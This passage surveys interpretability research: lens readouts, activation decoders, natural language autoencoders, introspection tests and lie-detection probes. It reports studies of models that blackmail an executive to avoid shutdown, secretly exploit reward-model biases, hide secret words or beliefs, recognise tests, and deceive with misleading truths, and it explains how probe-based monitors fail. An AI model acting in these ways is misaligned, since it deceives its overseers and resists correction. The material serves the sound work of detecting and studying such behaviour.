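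This limits the lens's use for safety, because a model may be acting deceptively even if "fake" and "secretly" don't appear while it writes code. Gurnee and colleagues point out that training could make a harmful behaviour so routine that it no longer passes through J-space, just as counting characters does not pass through it.

Even when a word appears in the readout, the model may not be using it for the task. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model continued the passage as when it named the language, but changing it affected only the tasks that required the model to name or reason about the language.

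### Suggesting and confirming

Nanda concludes that the J-lens is better at suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than at confirming them. He was impressed by a case in which Opus 4.5 searched the web for research on how language models work, and an auditing program returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. While the model read the false results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on his own.

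The lens also gave a hint of one model's hidden goal. An earlier research group had trained the model to satisfy supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the readout even before the model answered ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden goal. But Nanda warns that such narrow training can keep the training topic present in a model's internal state all the time, so goals that arise in other ways may be harder to spot.

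Confirming a hypothesis by removing words is harder. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "testing". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. They infer that the model had refrained from blackmail partly because it recognized the test.

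Nanda offers a more mundane explanation. Removing the vectors may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested will reason differently from then on. He still expects some real effect, but this experiment can't separate it from the effect of the missing words. The swaps on short questions don't have this problem, because they change the first word of the answer before the model has written anything that could influence it.

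### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. It holds that the brain does most of its work in specialized systems that run separately and without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of these systems, and people can then report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues see J-space as a counterpart because it supports reporting and flexible reasoning, while more routine processing goes on without it. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

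Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find the parallel striking but list several differences. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of signals, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but J-space consists of directions in the same numbers that carry everything else. A human workspace has a very small capacity, while about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, though many of these belong to the same idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at once.

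Dehaene and Naccache also noted at first that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. This looks more like ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache say it remains unclear whether the limits on J-space resemble those of the human workspace.

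Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about the word "workspace". They think the experiments provide strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but these representations could reach the rest of the network by many independent mechanisms. A unified stream would require shared mechanisms for letting information in and passing it on, and a full global workspace would also have to connect specialized modules. The researchers did find a group of attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. With these heads disabled, the model reported implanted thoughts in 9 percent of trials instead of 54 percent. Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive, because the scores used to identify the heads are averages and each head might copy only fragments of J-space.

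## Descriptions in sentences and the model's own reports

The J-lens returns single words, which a person has to turn into a hypothesis. Several newer methods have a language model write whole sentences from a hidden state. Sentences can express relations that a list of words leaves out. But a language model can write a plausible sentence from very little information, so it is harder to tell whether the content came from the hidden state.

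### From a hidden state to an answer

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, require no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text and copies the hidden state of one token, usually the last. A second copy of the model, the decoder, then processes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Which sport does ? play?" The researcher overwrites the hidden state at the placeholder with the copied one, and the decoder continues as if it had computed that state itself. If the state came from the end of "LeBron James", the answer should be "basketball". *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests a version of SelfIE that puts the copied state into five placeholders in a row.

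Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes on six kinds of facts with Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy was highest for athletes' sports, at 73 percent, and averaged 38 percent across the six kinds. This scoring is generous, because the usual procedure inserts the state at each layer of the decoder in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the correct answer.

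LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states. The training examples come from conversations in which the target model follows an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determines the right answer, and training adjusts the decoder's weights towards it. In Li and colleagues' tests, this decoder averaged 64 percent on the six kinds of facts and reached 84 percent on sports.

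Activation oracles extend LatentQA to a wider mix of training tasks ("activation" is another word for a hidden state). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose hidden states it receives. The oracle also adds the target's state v to its own state h at the placeholder instead of overwriting it:

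h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then h has length 5, so v becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Researchers can therefore insert states from different layers, or differences between states, without further adjustment.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle read hidden states from prompts that don't contain the word and named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. But on one of the three tests with secrets, a method that uses no hidden states did better.

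### Rebuilding the state from its description

Training a decoder on questions requires answers that researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by trying to rebuild the hidden state from its description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model. Each training step goes like this:

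1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, produces an estimate ĥ of the hidden state.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which works like R² for a probe. A reconstructor that always guesses the average hidden state scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both it and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to the chosen token. This initial training alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4.

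The method is most useful when researchers don't know what question to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

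Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an AI agent to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Other researchers had trained that model on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in the programs that score a model's answers, and then trained it to secretly exploit those biases. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools.

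### Where the answer comes from

If a decoder outputs "basketball", it may have recovered only the name "LeBron James" from the hidden state and supplied the sport from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. To see how much text inversion could explain, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without hidden states.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
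|---|---|---|
| One hidden state (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All hidden states from one layer (LatentQA) | 64% | 61% |
| The text itself | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's hidden states and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 64 percent. Success on these questions therefore shows little beyond the fact that the hidden states identify the text, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved in general.

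The decoder may also answer from its own knowledge instead of the target model's internal state. Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people and questioned the decoder about them. When the facts fitted the names, so that one could guess a country from a surname, the LatentQA decoder got the country right 72 percent of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3 percent of the time, and with made-up countries and foods it was never right. They also tested a decoder trained on the biographies with a target model that hadn't seen them. Depending on the question, the decoder's answers still matched the biographies 12 to 45 percent of the time, though some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

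But some decoders do get information from the hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. An untrained decoder got about 5 percent of the answers right and an activation oracle about 14 percent in open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent right. The oracles had no training on the invented people, so the improvement is hard to explain unless they used the target's hidden states. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for autoencoders. For 12 models trained to conceal a word, the descriptions included the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, although the verbalizers had no training on those models.

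By this standard, the result with the invented Oxford study is weaker evidence that the tool reads the model's current state. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the suspect model, so it had the study in its weights and could have mentioned it without finding it in the hidden state. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what is wrong with the model.

### Controls that would settle a case

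Suppose a decoder reads the last hidden state of a story and writes "The key is in Ana's coat". It should be compared with a model that gets the story and the question but no hidden state. If that model does just as well, the decoder has added nothing to reading the story. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Building Better Activation Oracles* on a harder question, why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. When their decoder was given the last 50 hidden states, its answers averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, better than those of Qwen3-8B with the full text. When it was given only the last state, its answers averaged 1.26.

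A researcher can also replace the hidden state with one from a story in which the key ends up in the drawer. If the description doesn't change, the decoder isn't using the state. If it does change, text inversion could still explain the result, because the new state identifies the new story. To rule that out, the researcher has to ask about something the text doesn't determine, such as a concealed word or a concept they have added to the state.

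Even then, a description can contain the right answer by accident, so one has to count how often that happens. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), each target model had a different word to find. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model, but "book" appeared in 40 percent of them for one family of models, so its appearance in a description of the right model is weak evidence.

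These controls help evaluate the strong claim that autoencoders can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden states. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but they also changed the text, so a verbalizer that recognizes test-like text on its own would give the same result. Steering is a better control because it changes the hidden states directly. Adding a vector for "being tested" raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows that the verbalizer responds to such a vector, but not that it reliably detects awareness of being tested when nobody has added one.

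A decoder's answer usually doesn't show whether it is a guess. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that an oracle's own confidence ratings were useless, but that agreement among 20 sampled answers was informative. Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer to the secret-word task only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, but 94.3 percent of those answers were right, compared with 46.6 percent without the filter. However, agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, because a decoder that always guesses "book" would also give matching answers every time.

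### Why good reconstruction is not proof

"A casual sentence about food" is a plausible description of thousands of hidden states, but nobody could rebuild a particular one from it. Good reconstruction is better evidence than plausibility because it requires a description that narrows down the possible states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases.

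Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed the description so that even numbers were penalized, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't specify which number to give, it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose.

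*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a state and still be wrong about it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they may still help the reconstructor, because they convey that the text is about someone's real name and the last two look a bit like "Grizzell".

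Such confabulation is common. Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant. The confabulation figures compare the descriptions with the text, so a true claim about what the model had inferred, such as that the user is Russian, would also count as unsupported.

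Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives and checking whether the score fell. For one of the released autoencoders, it fell noticeably for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the score also held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests it mostly reflects the gist of the description.

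The two halves of an autoencoder can also develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "blue" whenever a story is about a merchant. The reconstructor can learn that "blue" means a merchant, so the false word improves the score. Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard runs on artificial texts whose facts he knew exactly. He detected them with a separately trained reconstructor, which depended much less on the coded words but still depended on the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But these tests could miss a code like the one above, because a paraphrase or translation of "blue" keeps the same false meaning.

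Reconstruction can even fail to reward a true statement. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Learning that it is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0) rules out half the options, but the average of those two is still (0, 0), so the best single guess is no more accurate than before. Lek and colleagues therefore reward descriptions for narrowing the range of possible states. In three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of confabulation.

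In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that results on all their tests improved early in training but some later got worse, so longer training isn't a simple remedy either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking any resulting hypothesis by other means.

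### Asking the model itself

A simpler approach is to ask the model what is in its own hidden states. But a model trained on human writing can talk convincingly about inner states whether or not it has access to any. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in October 2025, tests such reports by putting a known concept into the hidden states.

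Researchers first tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into it. In some trials they add a vector for a concept to the model's hidden states, and in control trials they add nothing. The model then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The text is the same either way, so text inversion can't give the answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified a vector for text in capital letters. It reported the injection immediately. This timing matters because a model that had already started writing in capitals could infer the injection from its own output.

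At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, according to the online post *Introspection or entropy?* A model's failure to report a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent. The 20 percent figure is also hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, because a model that reports noticing something just as often without an injection has detected nothing. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Lindsey co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

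Control trials without an injection don't rule out the possibility that a strong injection might disturb the model so much that it becomes more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* re-examines the result in open models, with the related concern that it may reflect uncertainty in the model's predictions rather than introspection. A useful control would be to inject the same vector and ask an unrelated question whose answer is clearly "no".

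A correct name for the concept is harder to explain this way, but the concept's vector may just make the model more likely to say the word. The version of this experiment with J-lens vectors partly answers that objection, because the model named the concept only where it was reporting the thought. Still, noticing that something is unusual and naming the concept seem to be separate abilities. Large open models can do the first even when they can't reliably do the second, and their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". So a model that reports a thought about apples could have detected something real and then guessed the word.

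Models can also learn to make these reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, after training, correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept that had not been injected during training. It is much harder to check whether such a model would also report accurately on hidden states that arise from ordinary text, because no researcher has injected a known concept to compare with the report.

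## When a readout is called a belief

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell, from a language model's hidden state, whether the sentence the model had just read was true. Even if such a probe works, it may not be reading what the model believes. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones could reflect many other things, such as what people commonly say, what a character in the text thinks, or which answer the conversation calls for.

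### Probes trained on true and false sentences

The dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell used the models OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one subject.

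In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the experiment with a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters. Their probes were right 69 to 88 percent of the time on the original six topics. The original data contained almost no negations, so they then tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
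|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so the probes in the third column did worse than a coin toss. The extra training included the original version of every test sentence and 550 negated sentences about companies, but it didn't help much.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce a better probe. Their more general objection is that researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled. Nobody can give an uncontroversial label to "France is hexagonal" or to a claim about the minimum wage and unemployment. Among the sentences that remain, the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would score well. The disputed sentences that could be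 used to distinguish these properties are also the ones on which people most want to know what the model thinks.

A probe's output can also be accurate without matching what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels could learn to reverse a model's systematic mistakes.

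### Consistency instead of labels

In 2022 Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻). The probe gives each sentence a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes the probe if the two numbers don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops it from outputting 0.5 every time. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The loss doesn't depend on whether the earth is actually flat.

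Levinstein and Herrmann report that the original probes were often more than 80 percent accurate, and on average slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while calling it false. But on GPT-J, the only forward-only model in the study, accuracy was 62.1 percent. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero and accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers, like Burns and colleagues, had adjusted the hidden states to hide that difference.

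Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this can happen with any yes-or-no feature. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, in any pattern at all, and set

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and training might still tend to find the one for truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, which CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly.

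In a more realistic version of the distraction, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another version, the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

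Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film reviews, the probe may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. But they expect later methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules won't single out the model's own.

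### Truth before and after the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data in 2023, but chose simpler sentences and included negations and combinations of two statements. They found linear directions for truth that worked across topics and sentence structures. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones, while one trained on both kinds about a single topic also works on other topics. The paper's own classifier reached 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent on more complex lies.

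To see why the negated sentences matter, suppose a hidden state contains one number for whether the sentence is true and another for whether it would be true without the word "not".

| Sentence | True as written | True without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The numbers are the same for the first two sentences, so a probe trained on sentences like these could use either number. If it uses the one on the right, it gets every negated sentence wrong.

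*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, a direction like the right-hand column explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and a direction for truth as written explained about 10 percent. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had studied, each explained about 33 percent. In later layers, the direction for truth as written explained more than the other. Plausibly, the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", which even a static table of word vectors could supply, and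 the effect of "not" appears in later layers.

The direction also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues tested equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany. Probes could decode truth only much later in the network for these than for simple facts, and they became less reliable when the model had to work out and store intermediate results. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and could make probes transfer better between factual tasks. The probes may therefore be partly detecting the model's response to being asked for a judgment.

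All these scores compare the probe's output with the truth, which is the wrong standard for a belief probe when the model is mistaken. If a model miscalculates 37 + 15 as 53, a perfect belief probe should classify "37 + 15 = 53" as true, but the test would count this as an error.

### Lies, roles and misleading truths

Detecting a lie requires knowing what the speaker takes to be true. Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies, uses the model's other answers as a proxy for this. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

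In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes on hidden states, one used the probabilities of the model's output, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When prompts gave the models a motive to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after verifying the belief in the models' written reasoning and checking that it carried over to other tasks. Both probes and the detector based on probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. The drop in the probes' accuracy is still worrying, because a prompt that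 encourages lying changes the text the model reads, so a probe could partly be detecting the prompt.

Role play makes it harder to say what a lie is. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may write that the moon landing was faked, which is false but is what the character would sincerely say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. They tested whether eight published probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that detecting the character did not help.

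A model can also deceive without saying anything false. If a user asks whether it has tested a program, it might answer "I wrote a full set of tests" without mentioning that it never ran them. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect probe for falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

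### A direction that flips during a conversation

People usually train a truth probe once, on short texts, and then hope to use it on long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether the direction keeps its meaning. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer to predict whether it was factual. For each question, they then computed

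margin = score of the factual answer − score of the other answer

and added up the margins. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −1, the margin is 4. A negative total means that the probe prefers the false answers.

The researchers first told the model that today is "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative, so the probe had been following the expected answer, at least in part. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelling the true answers as factual. The resulting direction stayed correct whether the model was meant to give true or false answers.

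But it flipped anyway in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Factual answers to general questions kept their higher scores throughout, but on questions about the topic of the conversation the scores reversed. The model's own answers changed as well:

| Questions | Correct answers, no conversation | Correct answers, after the conversation |
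|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the cleaner case, since people disagree about what the right answers on machine consciousness are.

The reversal shows that the probe doesn't track truth, but the probe could still track belief, since a good belief probe should change if the conversation changes the model's mind. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role instead. When they gave it a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as each side spoke, which would be very strange behavior for beliefs. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma took part in. Stories about the same kinds of subjects, clearly presented as fiction, had much less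 effect. A single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier statements about chakras moved the scores a good part of the way back.

This is a serious problem for anyone using a fixed probe as a monitor. They might check the probe during a conversation with a few questions whose answers are known. In these experiments, general questions would have given no warning, because the probe's readings on them stayed correct while its readings on the relevant questions reversed. Only questions with known answers on the topic itself would have revealed the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering can reverse. A vector that pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions at the start pushed it towards "no" after the conversation, although this didn't happen with the questions about consciousness. CCS did even worse than the labelled probe and sometimes got general questions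 wrong after a long conversation.

The study covers only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The effect was clear in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so it may not go away as models improve. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a direction can represent truth in single questions but not in conversations.

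### Four conditions, applied to one probe

None of these failures shows that language models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a system that only predicts the next word can't be tracking truth. They say it confuses what a system is for with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track many truths because doing so is useful. But a truth direction isn't necessarily a sign of belief. Lampinen and colleagues cite an argument by Ravfogel and others that it can arise from co-occurrence, this time between whole sentences, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near false ones.

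*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the same two philosophers, sets out conditions that a representation would have to meet to count as a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, mostly following the paper's own discussion.

| Condition | What it requires | Marks and Tegmark's direction |
|---|---|---|
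| Accuracy | Correct on statements the model should know | Good on simple, unambiguous sentences |
| Coherence | Opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, the same verdict on paraphrases, and sensible verdicts on combinations | Partial: affirmative and negated sentences about cities seem to have different directions |
| Uniformity | The same readout works for every subject | Weak evidence against |
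| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Some evidence from edits |

For the last condition, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false and edited the hidden state along the truth direction. A systematic change in the probabilities of "True" and "False" is evidence that the model uses the direction. However, the model was about to answer "True" or "False", so the edit could be changing that answer rather than a belief behind it.

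A belief should also affect what a model does when nobody mentions truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes a prompt in which it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If editing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the representation functions partly as a belief. This kind of test still requires an assumption about the model's aims, because a model trying to get someone wet would also need to know what umbrellas do.

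Uniformity is a different sort of requirement, included partly because a single readout for every subject would be useful to researchers. A model could track truth with one mechanism for geography and another for arithmetic, and the paper allows that it would still have beliefs in some sense. The paper also leaves open whether beliefs should be stable over time, though it suggests that some should survive new information within a conversation. The direction in Gemma would fail that test on the chakra questions.

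### Attributing belief from behaviour

People attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could look inside a brain. Decision theory gives a precise way to do this from people's choices. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. On this view, we attribute a belief to a model because of a stable pattern in what it says and does, and a direction in its hidden states is at most part of the explanation for that pattern. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* takes this approach and defines belief by the answers a model consistently gives.

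*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* objects that behaviour is poor evidence of what a language model believes, because a model can't collect a dollar, may not want one, and only produces text. However, researchers can inspect and edit a model's internal states in ways they can't with a person's. The point about limited behaviour is weaker now than it was in 2024, because models also search the web, run programs and carry out long tasks, which gives them many more ways to show what they take to be true.

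Levinstein and Herrmann raise another unresolved difficulty. Everything in the prompt can affect the answer, so no neutral prompt reveals what the model "really" thinks. Anyone using a behavioural definition would have to say that Gemma lost its beliefs about chakras during one conversation, or else explain why answers given outside that conversation count for more. A model trained to hide a belief poses a harder problem because its answers are misleading.

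In practice the two approaches overlap. Liars' Bench uses ordinary answers to decide what counts as a lie, and Cooney used written reasoning and performance on other tasks to establish what the models believed before testing the probes. The condition of use also requires that an edit to the internal state change the model's behaviour. Behaviour across many situations is currently the better basis for saying that a model believes something. A probe may then help show when the belief is active, but it has to be tested separately on each kind of text.

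### Emotions, represented and felt

Emotions raise a similar problem. Dehaene and colleagues cite Sofroniew and others (2026) for the observation that Claude shows continuous variations in emotional intensity, a claim that can mean several things. To continue a story about a desperate man well, a model has to represent his desperation, just as it represents Alice's opinion of a film. Decoding the emotion from the model's hidden states shows only that the model represents it, and in Barenholtz's test even averaged word vectors often identified the emotion of a story.

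A functional emotion would be a state that changes the model's behaviour roughly as the emotion changes a person's. Suppose a "desperation" direction became active when the model itself kept failing at a programming task, and strengthening it made the model more likely to cheat. This would be evidence of a functional state, and researchers could test it with the same interventions they use for other concepts. It would not show that the model feels anything, because the experiment measures only what the state does.

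Whether feeling requires anything further depends on one's theory of consciousness. Dehaene and colleagues hold that being conscious of something means having it in the global workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine with the right functions could in principle be conscious. They require that information be available for flexible use throughout the system and that the system monitor itself. They see signs of both in Claude, but urge caution because it has no body or lasting memory of events and its sense of self differs from a person's. Someone who thinks feeling involves more than function would not accept the same evidence, however good it became.

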